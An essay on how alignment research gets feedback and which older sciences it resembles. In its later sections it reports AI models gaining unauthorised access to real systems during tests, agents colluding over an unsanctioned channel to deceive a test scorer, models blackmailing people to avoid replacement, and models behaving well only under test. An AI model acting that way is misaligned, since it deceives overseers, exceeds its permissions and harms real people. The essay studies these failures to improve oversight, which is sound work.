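The philosopher Derek Turner objects that plentiful traces don't guarantee an answer, because the surviving traces may fit several explanations equally well. Some questions about the past will probably stay open for this reason, but it is hard to say which. The colour of dinosaurs seemed likely to be one of them until 2010, when researchers worked out the colours of some feathered species from tiny pigment structures in their fossils.

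Adrian Currie, another philosopher, thinks Cleland concentrates too much on traces. Scientists also use the ways past facts constrain one another. For example, someone who knows roughly how much a dinosaur weighed can work out something about how much it ate, even if no trace of its meals survives.

These cases suggest that "fields without decisive experiments" is too broad a reference class. It groups palaeontology with theology, although palaeontologists can settle some of their biggest disputes. By Reichenbach's rule, the class should be narrower, because a field's prospects depend on whether telling evidence exists for its researchers to find.

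### Is alignment research like archaeology?

In *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (2022), Adam Shimi compares alignment research with archaeology, geology and evolutionary biology. Researchers in these fields often can't observe or recreate what they study, and alignment researchers can't yet observe the powerful systems that worry them. Shimi considers this a serious handicap, but not one unique to alignment.

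Lack of direct access is one of six difficulties that Shimi lists. Another is that alignment researchers may not get a second attempt if they are wrong about a sufficiently powerful AI. The Apollo engineers, by contrast, saw engines explode and metal sheets warp, and kept testing until things stopped breaking. Archaeologists can also recover from mistakes, because a wrong date for a tomb kills nobody and a colleague can correct it later. Shimi finds each difficulty in some other field, but thinks alignment is unusual in having them all at once.

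Angelou objects that archaeologists agree on how to study their subject while alignment researchers don't. She is right, but Shimi is comparing what researchers can observe, not how far they agree. The two are connected, however. Archaeologists trust radiocarbon dating partly because Willard Libby and his colleagues tested it in the 1940s on objects whose ages they already knew, including wood from Egyptian tombs. Alignment researchers can test a method the same way on today's models, such as model organisms with known flaws, but they have no superhuman systems with known goals on which to check whether it still works.

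Shimi concluded from the history of difficult sciences that answers tend to come from many people working on a problem in different ways. In 2022 he set up Refine, a three-month programme at the AI company Conjecture that helped newcomers develop unusual approaches to alignment. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* explains the reasoning and cites Currie's book on the historical sciences in support.

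Producing many hypotheses worked for palaeontologists because the iridium and quartz evidence later eliminated most of them. Refine planned to have established alignment researchers judge the results, so it relied on the kind of personal judgement that Byrnes thinks can't reliably eliminate bad ideas. More variety makes it more likely that somebody has the right answer, but without evidence to choose between the answers, it may just give the field more schools of thought.

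Cleland's asymmetry is the main reason the comparison with archaeology fails for claims about future AI. An extinction event 66 million years ago left iridium all over the world, but an AI that nobody has built has left no traces. Predicting how it will behave is more like predicting a volcanic eruption.

That position isn't always hopeless. In 1991 volcanologists forecast the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines in time for tens of thousands of people to leave. They could because they had studied the deposits from its earlier eruptions and knew from other volcanoes what the warning signs looked like. The eruption hadn't happened yet, but it belonged to a class of events that had left plenty of traces. The constraints that Currie describes can also help with things that don't exist yet, as when an engineer uses the strength of steel to rule out a bridge design. But people learned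 those constraints by studying animals and steel, and nobody knows which regularities in today's AI systems will hold for much more capable ones.

Cleland's advantage does apply to failures that have already happened. Someone investigating why an AI system deceived its users can look for a smoking gun in its logs, its training data and the model itself. They can also rerun the model under the same conditions, whereas a palaeontologist can't rerun an asteroid impact. But the evidence may be easier to destroy. A killer has to remove each physical trace separately, while a computer may record an action in only one log, and an AI system with access to that log could erase the record with a single command.

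## The case for comparing part by part

Archaeology and medicine each resemble some parts of alignment research much more than others. Someone who notices this may look for a past science that matches each kind of work instead of one that matches the whole field.

Shimi's general argument, made in 2022, is that a method that works in one field may fail in another because researchers in different fields face different kinds of problems. He argued that physicists' habit of guessing simple functions, for example, would fail in some other fields. He complained that the famous philosophers of science, such as Karl Popper, Kuhn and even Feyerabend, wanted a few simple rules for every science.

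Scientists already use many different methods. Chemists make molecules that don't exist in nature to test the limits of their theories, and historians of Rome compare texts with what archaeologists dig up. *When do we want all our research eggs in the same paradigm* cites Currie's description of historical scientists as "omnivores", who use whatever method suits the problem in front of them. Currie compares this to finding your way around an unfamiliar city, where the best method depends on what you know and how the city is laid out.

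Shimi's thesis is hard to deny, but it leaves open which differences between problems matter most. In 2025, Carlsmith pointed to differences in how people can check the work.

### Sorting research by how people check it

Carlsmith calls research "number-go-up" when its goal is to improve a precise measurement, such as how well a model predicts internet text. Some alignment research is like this, for example when a team tries to reduce how often a model cheats on its tasks.

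The questions in normal science are vaguer, but Carlsmith thinks scientists answer them fairly well because they can run more experiments or check the mathematics. He thinks fields do worse where this is difficult. Neuroscientists, for example, have limited access to the brain, and economists often can't run controlled experiments. By this standard, researchers who study existing AI models are unusually well placed.

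In conceptual research, such as philosophy and futurism, people reach a view by thinking and arguing, but they don't get to check it against the answer. Questions about the future eventually get answers, but people need to judge the forecasts before then.

Carlsmith's use of "normal science" may confuse readers of Kuhn, because Kuhn considered Einstein's relativity a revolution, the opposite of normal science. Carlsmith agrees that relativity was a giant conceptual breakthrough, but he counts it as normal science because physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions. General relativity predicted that the Sun would bend passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian figure, and astronomers who photographed the 1919 eclipse got results close to that prediction.

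Work can also move between categories. In 2018, researchers proposed having two AIs debate in front of a human judge, who would decide which was right. Carlsmith counts this as conceptual research because nobody could test it properly at the time, but it would be empirical if someone proposed it today.

*Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* proposes deliberately turning auditing into a science that measures progress by a score. Each tool for auditing AI models would be judged by how much it helps an AI auditor find the problems in a standard set of test models. A critic replied that "numbers-go-up science" is an oxymoron, because great science produces new concepts that can't be compared numerically with the old ones. The author answered that a good way to prove an insight is to solve a problem nobody else can, as atomic physicists did in 1945 by producing a bigger explosion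 per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible. The critic responded that predicting which open problems Darwin's theory would solve is about as hard as inventing the theory. The critic is right about theories as important as Darwin's, but most auditing tools are far more modest, and a score is a reasonable way to rank them.

### Checking that nothing is missing

The alignment researcher John Wentworth challenged Carlsmith in a comment with conflicting figures for neurotransmitters, the chemicals that nerve cells use to signal to one another. Some sources said that cells reabsorb certain neurotransmitters in about 1 millisecond, while others said about 10. Wentworth thinks the lower figure came from timing how long the chemical took to leave the gap between two cells. The people who reported it had assumed that reabsorption clears the gap, but he believes the chemical mostly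 drifts out.

Wentworth imagines a researcher who trusts only experiments. She repeats both measurements, gets the same two numbers, and concludes that biology is messy. To find the mistake, she would have to ask whether one of the experiments measured what its authors thought it did. Wentworth considers this question conceptual, and he expects that some alignment experiments contain the same kind of mistake.

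Carlsmith replied that noticing the mistake takes conceptual thinking but isn't conceptual research in his sense. Once someone suggests that reabsorption takes longer than clearing the gap, others can probably test the idea. For example, a laboratory could block reabsorption with a drug and see whether the gap still clears in a millisecond.

Wentworth wasn't satisfied, because he can usually check an AI's claim that a paper has missed something specific, but he has no way to check that nothing is missing when it says the paper looks good. Chatbots have already approved ideas of his that contained a basic confusion. Carlsmith answered that this problem doesn't seem special to alignment, since AI companies face something similar when they ask an AI to suggest a more efficient network design. That is a fair reply about how hard the work is to automate, but missing something can do more harm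 in alignment. A company that misses a better design still has one that works, but if it misses a flaw in its safety argument, it may release a dangerous model.

People can sometimes estimate how much they have missed. Suppose two reviewers read the same set of papers separately. One finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10, including 6 of the first reviewer's 12. The second reviewer seems to catch about half of all flaws, so the total is probably about

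12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Together they have found 16, which leaves about 4. But this assumes that the reviewers miss different things. If neither questions an assumption, the flaws it causes won't show up in either list or in the estimate. In Wentworth's neurotransmitter example, for instance, every reader who took the assumption for granted would have missed the mistake.

Byrnes thought Carlsmith's three categories were a distraction, and that he should just have used a scale from easy to hard to verify. Carlsmith agreed that this is what ultimately matters, but he wanted to explain what makes work easy or hard to verify. His approach is more useful for choosing a past field, because two results can be equally hard to check for different reasons. Perhaps the experiments are too expensive in one case, and nobody agrees on what would count as success in the other. Bowkis and colleagues also point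 out that a task without clear criteria can still be easy to check. It is hard to specify what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but almost anyone can recognise one.

### Four pieces of work

Consider a training method that improves a model's score on a deception benchmark. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent methods for reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including saying things the model privately knows to be false. They scored each method on several benchmarks by the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

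share = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

They then combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers together and takes the *n*th root. A method with shares of 50%, 50% and 0% gets a score of zero, while an ordinary average would give it 33%. This stops an agent from winning by doing well on only some of the benchmarks. For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

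The rise in these numbers is easy to check, but its significance is harder to judge. Chen and colleagues themselves call such tests only proxies for how a model will behave in use. *DecepEval* (2026) tested nine leading models and found that a model with a low rate of deception in neutral conditions can become much more deceptive when given an inducement, sometimes enough to reverse the rankings. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) found that most deception benchmarks test mainly for made-up statements and much less for omissions and misleading framing.

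The nearest match is therefore clinical medicine, specifically a drug that improves a surrogate endpoint. The drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats killed people, but drugs that lower blood pressure do prevent strokes. Doctors know this because they ran trials that counted strokes.

A claim about what a circuit computes is closer to a claim in neuroscience. A circuit is a part of a network that supposedly does a particular job. Researchers can't confirm what it does just by watching the network's output. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports that equally accurate networks can use different circuits. Researchers have to interfere with the parts and see what changes. In the paper's audit of 223 circuit claims by this method, 220 held up.

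AI interpretability research can also repeat neuroscience's mistakes. Researchers once put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations, and a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to social emotions. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), several popular methods for explaining neural networks can make the same kind of mistake, producing plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and haven't learned anything. The paper recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. AI researchers can easily include a random network in such a test, but neuroscientists have no randomly wired brain to use for comparison.

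The proof of a theorem about idealised agents belongs in the same reference class as mathematics. But Carlsmith notes that much of the value of formal alignment work is supposed to come from its definitions. Judging whether a definition captures what people mean by "agent" or "goal" is conceptual research, because no proof can show that it does.

Economic theory has had the same problem. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few reasonable-looking conditions will choose as if they were maximising expected utility. The proof is still valid, but in the early 1950s Maurice Allais described pairs of gambles in which many people's choices break one of the conditions. Economists had to run experiments to learn when the theorem described real people well enough, and alignment theorists will have to do the same with real networks.

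In the 1930s, mathematicians proposed several very different definitions of what a person can calculate by following rules, and these turned out to pick out exactly the same functions. Nobody can prove that the definitions match the everyday idea, but their agreement convinced nearly everyone that they do. Alignment theorists have no comparable agreement between definitions of "goal".

The last example is a judgement that a new model is safe to release. Carlsmith considers this at least partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one assessment, but he adds that the same is true in nuclear energy and aerospace. In a later essay, he says that philosophy is only one part of conceptual research, and suggests that much of the work on safety cases doesn't require AIs to do philosophy in very nearly the same way as humans. So a release decision is probably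 more like approving a nuclear reactor than like settling a question in ethics. Alignment may lack tasks where people can safely try something and learn from the outcome, so the best match is the early years of nuclear power, when engineers had few accidents to learn from.

In 1975, a worker looking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to some insulation. The fire disabled many safety systems at once, because systems meant to back each other up had cables running through the same space. Bowkis and colleagues worry about something similar in safety assessments. They imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a model has no hidden goals, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave.

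Suppose each of the ten studies has a 50% chance of missing a hidden goal. If they fail independently, all ten will miss it about once in 1,000 cases. But if there is also a 5% chance that their shared theory is false, which would make all ten miss the goal, the risk rises to just over 5%. An overall assessment that assumed independence would be far too confident, even if each paper had correctly stated its own uncertainty. Nuclear engineers have since been able to check their estimates against many thousands of reactor-years of operation, but an AI developer may not survive its early mistakes.

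### When one part decides the outcome

Even if most alignment research resembles fields with a good record, the hardest part could still decide the outcome. Suppose a safe release depends on getting four things right, and the chances of doing so are 95%, 95%, 90% and 40%. If the four are independent, the chance of getting them all right is only 32%, even though the average is 80%. Raising the first three to 100% would increase the overall chance only to 40%.

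People disagree about how much depends on the hardest part, conceptual research. Carlsmith has met people who think it is basically the only kind of alignment research that matters, and others who think it is basically irrelevant. He assumes that building a safe superintelligence will require a lot of it. But he is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts without making major conceptual advances that experiments can't check. He compares this to building an AI that can do physics, which doesn't require its makers to do much physics themselves. Still, someone would have to judge whether the alignment AI was safe to use, and he accepts that this judgement is partly conceptual.

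This is a good objection to averaging over the parts, but it is also a reason to separate them, since otherwise nobody would know which part was weakest. Comparing part by part also leaves a lot of room for bias. With four parts and three plausible fields for each, there are 81 combinations. An optimist can pick the most flattering field for every part, while a pessimist can always find a difference and conclude that no past field is any help.

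Angelou's warning applies to the pessimist. She argues that people tend to feel the problem they are working on is unique, much as they feel their sense of self is unique until others describe theirs. Alignment can seem peculiar because researchers have to solve a problem before it appears. She suspects this is less unusual than it looks, but grants that being unable to observe the technology is an extreme kind of uncertainty.

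Scientists have had to solve a problem in advance at least once before. In 1942, physicists planning the atomic bomb worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to judge the danger by calculation before anyone could test a bomb. They could do this because they already knew a good deal about how nuclei react and how hot gas loses energy.

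## How much feedback alignment research gets

The physicists who checked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere relied on decades of experiments that had exposed their earlier mistakes. Alignment researchers have had much less such feedback, meaning information from outside their own judgement that shows when they are wrong. People who compare the field with medicine tend to think it gets a fair amount, while those who compare it with philosophy think it gets almost none about the systems that matter most.

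### When to trust an expert's judgement

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that experts' intuitions are flawed, while the psychologist Gary Klein spent his studying people such as fire commanders, whose intuitions are often excellent. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), expected to disagree about when experts deserve trust, but they settled on the same two conditions:

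- The environment is regular, so that cues an expert could notice have a stable relationship to what happens later.
- The expert has had a chance to learn these relationships, through long practice and feedback that is quick and clear.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some can tell that a baby is developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests show it, and they soon find out whether they were right. Experts who make long-term political forecasts meet neither, and Philip Tetlock found that they did no better than untrained newspaper readers. A regular environment can still be uncertain, as in poker, where good players lose many hands but learn which bets pay off.

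People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. An early twentieth-century doctor often had a hunch that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling the patient's tongue. His hunches proved right because he was spreading the infection by not washing his hands between patients.

An expert's confidence is a poor guide to their skill. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman felt sure he could tell how well each officer candidate would do, and he remained sure even after the training school's results showed that his assessments were nearly worthless. Experts also tend to be better at some parts of their work than others. Auditors may be skilled at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and neither they nor their clients can easily see where the skill ends.

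Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, which matters less to a researcher who has a proof or a clean experiment. But deciding what a test score implies about a model's future conduct relies heavily on judgement. Suppose a researcher adjusts a training method and measures how often the model cheats on coding tasks. She gets an answer within days and can try again, so after a few hundred rounds she should be good at guessing which adjustments lower the score. She gets far fewer results, and gets them later, on whether a lower score means better behaviour in real work. She gets none on whether the method would work on a system much more capable than people. She may become justifiably confident about scores and then wrongly extend that confidence to superhuman systems.

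Alignment researchers, like the typhoid doctor, can also get feedback that wrongly confirms their beliefs. Suppose they retrain 100 flawed models, and the training fixes 70 but teaches the other 30 to behave well only during tests. All 100 then pass. The researchers conclude that their method always works, and they grow more confident each time they use it.

### How an error comes to light

Bowkis and colleagues apply a similar argument to whole fields. They think individual scientists have often judged badly, and that science has progressed anyway because people build on a mistaken idea until something fails, as happened with the aether.

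In 1881 Albert Michelson tried to detect the Earth's motion through the aether. He split a beam of light, sent the halves along two arms at right angles, and recombined them to make a pattern of bright and dark bands. If the Earth was moving through an aether, turning the apparatus should have shifted the bands. He saw no shift, but other physicists pointed out that he had calculated the expected shift wrongly. The true figure was half as large, too small for his equipment to rule out. So in 1887 he and Edward Morley tried again with longer arms. As a fraction of the distance between bands, the expected shift was

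(2*L*/λ) × (*v*/*c*)².

The arms of Michelson and Morley's interferometer had an effective length *L* of 11 metres, the light's wavelength λ was about 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ metres, and the Earth's speed *v* is about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light *c*. These values give a predicted shift of 0.4 fringes, and Michelson and Morley found less than a twentieth of that. Hendrik Lorentz and George FitzGerald still defended the aether, proposing that objects shrink in the direction of their motion. Einstein's theory made the aether unnecessary in 1905.

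Physicists had a precise prediction, an instrument that could check it, a second attempt without penalty, and 18 more years when the mistake hurt nobody. Bowkis and colleagues say that researchers who make AI more capable have a similar feedback loop, since they can train a model, measure it, adjust the training and repeat. In alignment, the result that would correct an error is a deployed system doing serious harm. Without a safe way to get that result, researchers might be unable to tell at any given moment whether most of the field's findings are right or most are wrong.

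### What it took to correct psychology

Bowkis and colleagues support their claim that psychology corrects itself less well than physics partly by citing *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015). In that study, the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, repeated 100 studies from articles that three leading journals had published in 2008, usually choosing the last experiment in the article. Each replication team asked the original authors for their materials and for comments on the plan, registered the plan publicly, and used enough participants to have a good chance of detecting an effect of the original size.

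Statistically significant results appeared in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the replications. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for about 16% of the variation in an outcome, and one of 0.2 for only 4%.

A real effect can miss significance by chance, so the 36% doesn't measure the share of findings that are true. When the researchers combined the old and new data, assuming that the original results were unbiased, 68% of the effects were significant. The strength of the original evidence predicted successful replication better than either team's experience and expertise did, which is a reason to be wary of trusting an alignment result because of who produced it.

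Psychologists did find their errors. According to The Psychologist, Brian Nosek, one of the project's leaders, told a press conference that the project showed science correcting itself. But the correction came seven years after the studies appeared, and the delay was tolerable in psychology.

Alignment researchers can copy a model in minutes, so they could repeat one another's experiments much faster, but they may not do it often. In a pilot for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, one reader checked whether ten alignment papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break the central claim. None did, although nine discussed their own limitations seriously. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%.

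More replication would help, but as with surrogate endpoints, it can't show whether a model with a better honesty score behaves more honestly.

### Model organisms and audits

A model organism is an AI model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw, so they know in advance what is wrong with it. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that this makes model organisms a good place to practise. A team can try to remove the flaw, see whether it succeeded and try again.

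Researchers have learned about inoculation prompting, for example, by building model organisms. A model that learns to cheat on its training tasks can start to behave badly in other ways too, but this is less likely if its instructions during training say that cheating is acceptable there. However, researchers can only build model organisms for flaws that somebody has already thought of.

AI companies also audit their models before release. In automated auditing, one AI system receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to provoke the model into misbehaving, and another judges the result. Outsiders run audits too. Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). They found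 no confirmed cases of sabotage, though two of the models often refused to take part.

When an audit finds nothing, the model may be safe, or the audit may have left out the situation in which it is unsafe. Researchers rarely learn which, but in the summer of 2026 some audited models misbehaved in real computer systems, and people could compare that behavior with the test results.

### The incidents of 2026

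In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

In a longer assessment that September, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misbehaviour this serious. Earlier tests had found milder forms of the same faults, namely recklessness in pursuit of a task and a habit of explaining away evidence for stopping. They had not shown how severe these faults could become, because the company had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

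The incidents gave slow and unclear feedback, which is poor by Kahneman and Klein's standard. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth incident, which had happened in January but was not discovered until August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had said they thought their targets were simulated. It later reran the models from points in the original transcripts, with some of the evidence changed. Claude Mythos 5, the model Anthropic was most worried about, mostly carried on when there were clearer signs that the systems were real, and stopped only when the signs were unmistakable. Anthropic now says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about the models' beliefs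 from what they said.

METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, investigated an incident at OpenAI. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had used an unsanctioned channel, and that agents had worked together for days to deceive the software that scored their test. A company that tests agents one at a time is unlikely to learn how a thousand of them will behave together.

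According to the full report, which beSpacific reposted, three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and focused on one week in July. They could not query the main model involved, so they could not check which tests would have exposed the problem beforehand.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in AISI's own tests, where it had deliberately given models internet access and switched off some safeguards. In October, AISI published a follow-up that replayed the scenario with Claude Mythos 5. Telling the model that its target was a real, unconnected person did not make it attack less often, although it often answered, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. At least for this model, asking whether an action is harmful is a poor way to predict whether it will take that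 action.

The incidents also let Anthropic learn from a mistake and try again, the sort of correction that Bowkis and colleagues fear alignment will lack. Anthropic built new tests from the incidents. In a simulated version of one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about the improvement, because the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

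### Do results carry over to stronger systems?

Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is optimistic in his essay *Alignment is not solved* (2026), subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable". In early 2025 he wrote a worried internal memo. Companies were making much heavier use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and some of the resulting models lied, cheated on tests and, in experiments, blackmailed people to avoid being replaced. He says the memo didn't hold up well. Over six months of 2025, successive Claude models did better and better in automated audits, and models from OpenAI and Google improved too. A few fairly simple additions to Claude's training reduced behaviour such as blackmail to almost nothing.

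Leike considered whether the models had merely learned to recognise tests. Anthropic found and removed a set of training data that had made one model much more aware of being tested. The model then became less aware of tests and also behaved better in them. If its good behaviour had been an act for the testers, it should have behaved worse.

He published this in January, before the incidents came to light. The incidents show that a model can score almost perfectly on known scenarios and still behave badly in one that nobody has tried. They don't refute him, since he called the audits very imperfect and the blackmail scenarios tested for something else.

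Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough, goes further than Leike. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) quotes his argument that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure. He thinks progress is too smooth for any new model to gain a decisive advantage. Hubinger agrees that a single model is unlikely to take over the world directly. He worries instead that a misaligned model will help design its successor and pass on its own goals, so that people lose their second try without noticing.

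Leike says that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because people can read what today's models do and judge whether it was wrong. Once they can't, he expects alignment work to feel like improving the score on a test that you can't look at and don't fully trust. Hubinger makes a similar point about the flaws found so far, noting that blackmail is easy to detect when the model writes down its reasons. He adds that companies have done little training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, where a model does better by gathering money and influence. He considers such training the most likely source of serious misalignment, and results from current models provide little evidence about it.

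Leike, like Carlsmith, answers that people only need to build an AI about as good as they are at alignment research. He adds that they will still be able to read its work. This makes the jump smaller, but the AI's conclusions would be about systems nobody had tested.

Hubinger hopes that interpretability will keep providing feedback when behaviour no longer does, because a model's internal activity should be harder to fake. This is plausible but unproven. When Anthropic checked whether Mythos 5's statements differed from its internal state, it found only weak evidence that they did. For now, it seems reasonable to trust alignment results about models whose work people can check, though less than the scores suggest, and to treat claims about stronger systems as forecasts.

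### What this does to the comparisons

Medicine is a good comparison for current models because the incidents resemble side effects that trials missed and that led to better tests once doctors noticed them. The comparison doesn't help with a system whose first serious failure could leave no chance to improve the tests.

Physics looks worse as a forecast of how alignment research will go, since physicists rejected the aether using kinds of tests that alignment researchers can't run on the systems they most want to understand. But the argument for wanting a theory is stronger, because the audits were a poor guide to how even existing models would behave in an unfamiliar situation. The evidence hardly affects the comparison with theoretical computer science, because people can check a proof regardless of how the models behave.

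The incidents make alignment research look more like fields that had no shared paradigm. Within six weeks, Anthropic changed its interpretation of the same transcripts from operational failure to misalignment, partly because researchers have no accepted way to tell what a model believes. The audits also fell short of Kuhn's condition of consistent prediction, at least for severe misbehaviour.

Comparing alignment research to fields that lack decisive experiments now looks wrong for many disputes about existing models, since Anthropic revised its first account after rerunning the models with some of the evidence changed. The comparison still fits disputes about superhuman systems. This difference is a reason to compare each part of alignment research with past sciences separately. Another reason is Kahneman and Klein's view that experts are usually skilled at some parts of their work and not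 others.

### Forecasts that could settle it

Researchers can make almost any result fit their views afterwards, so the best evidence would be predictions they write down before the next models exist. Hubinger has come close to this. In early 2024 he put the chance of catastrophic misalignment from pretraining alone, in which a model only learns to predict text, at 5–10%. By late 2025 he had lowered it to 1–5% because much larger models had shown no sign of it. He had put the chance of catastrophe from training on long real-world tasks at 20–25%, but companies had not yet done enough of that training to test his view. Researchers also can't score forecasts of catastrophe in time for the scores to be useful.

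Forecasts of ordinary misbehaviour are easier to score. Before a company trains its next model, researchers could state how likely it is to fail each of a set of new tests that the company hasn't seen. A standard measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

A forecaster's score is the average squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the model fails the test and 0 if it passes, so lower scores are better. Suppose the model fails 3 tests out of 10. Someone who gave every test a 30% chance of failure scores 0.21, and an optimist who gave every test 5% scores 0.27. A theorist who gave 80% to the three tests the model failed and 10% to the rest scores 0.02. If one school of researchers kept beating a simple guess that each new model will behave like the last, that would show that the environment is regular enough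 to learn and that the school's members have learned it. If no school could, alignment researchers would look more like the political experts Tetlock studied.

Anthropic's simulated tests imply a forecast of this kind. If newer models really are less reckless, later searches of its transcripts should find fewer serious incidents for the same amount of testing.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying how people might supervise something smarter than themselves by using tasks that experts can check but other people can't. Non-experts would supervise an AI on these tasks, and experts would count the errors the non-experts missed. Researchers could also take a training method that works on one generation of models, apply it unchanged to the next and measure how much of the benefit remains. A method that loses a fifth of its benefit with each generation keeps about a third of it after five.

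A model that can hide its failures from the people scoring it could still pass such tests. To gauge how serious this problem is, researchers could train model organisms to conceal a flaw, mix them with sound models and ask other teams to tell them apart. If the teams did worse each time the models became more capable, that would be a strong reason to doubt good results from stronger systems.

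## How the size of a field changes the comparison

A training method gets far more scrutiny if a thousand people test it for five years than if three people do. Years are therefore a poor measure of work, since a hundred people need a thousand years to do as much as a hundred thousand people do in one. Yet people who compare alignment research with an older science usually ask how many years the older science took, as when they point out that thermodynamics came a century after the steam engine.

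The age of alignment research is misleading in the same way. The field is about 25 years old if it began with Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001. But if the number of researchers has grown by 21% a year, the rate found in a recent count, half of the field's work dates from the past 3.6 years.

### Olah's scale

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, drew a diagram of how hard alignment might be, with five marks: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, and no one has answered it since Stephen Cook posed it in 1971. Choosing a mark means choosing a reference class. Someone who picks Apollo expects money and a large workforce to solve alignment, while someone who picks P versus NP doubts that more money and people would help much.

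Hubinger uses the scale in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He thinks alignment is no harder than the steam engine if researchers only have to train away faults that are easy to detect, and in that case he doesn't expect them to fail. But he thinks Apollo-level difficulty is still very possible, because researchers have barely encountered the problems that first worried them. He is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P versus NP.

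*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that people could easily fail at alignment even if it is no harder than that. It describes Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769 after four years of work. He left out brakes, which steam pumps had never needed, and allegedly drove into a wall. Cugnot survived, but a developer who leaves a comparable safeguard out of a superintelligent AI may not get a chance to add it later.

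One commenter replied that a fair reading of Olah's scale already allows for this, so a problem with no second try belongs further along it. Another pointed out that "as hard as the steam engine" could mean either that the safety problems are similar or that solving them takes the same total effort, whatever people spend it on. On the second reading, you could crudely relabel the scale in person-hours.

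### Counting person-years

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (Dearnaley, 2026) tries to quantify the work on AI safety and on the older problems. Roger Dearnaley, an independent alignment researcher and former AI engineer, published the essay on the forum LessWrong in March. Claude Opus estimated the work on the older problems, and several Claude models and ChatGPT 5.2 estimated the work on AI safety. All the figures are Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from guessed quantities.

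| Problem | Period | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | about 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry, to the end of Apollo | 1903–1972 | 3.3–3.7 million |
| P versus NP, so far | 1971–2026 | 3,000–6,000 |
| AI safety and alignment, so far | 2001–2026 | 3,600–27,000 |

For steam, Dearnaley counted only people who worked mainly on safety. He couldn't separate safety from the rest of rocketry, so that row covers the whole field.

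Dearnaley then asked what each older field had achieved by the time it had received as much work as alignment has now. Steam engine safety reached 3,600 person-years around 1870. By then engineers had good safety valves and physicists had the first two laws of thermodynamics, but 75–88% of the work remained. The field reached 27,000 person-years between 1895 and the years just after 1900, when the work was nearly or completely finished. Few alignment researchers would say they are nearly finished, and many would deny they have got as far as steam engineers had by 1870. Dearnaley concludes that alignment is probably harder than steam engine safety.

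Rocketry reached 3,600 person-years around 1945, when Germany had the V-2, and 27,000 around 1954, when the American army was testing a successor. Most informed people in 1954 would have thought a Moon landing was decades away. Dearnaley feels that alignment is further along than that, so he places it below Apollo. He guesses that researchers have done about 10% of the work, or perhaps 20% excluding the more routine parts.

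The alignment range is very wide, but this matters less than you might expect, because fast-growing fields do most of their work late. If a field grows by a fraction *g* each year, the time it takes to multiply its total effort by *F* is

ln *F* / ln(1 + *g*).

The top of the alignment range is 7.5 times the bottom. A field growing 21% a year takes 10.6 years to grow by that factor. Rocketry, which grew faster in that period, took about nine years.

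The case for placing alignment below Apollo is weaker than the case for placing it above steam. Dearnaley's main evidence is that investors are betting heavily that companies can build and control AI as capable as people, whereas nobody was making a comparable bet on Moon rockets in 1954. But investors may be confident about building it without having thought much about controlling it. Person-years only let him choose which year of rocketry to compare with the present. He still has to judge which field was further along without a measure of progress.

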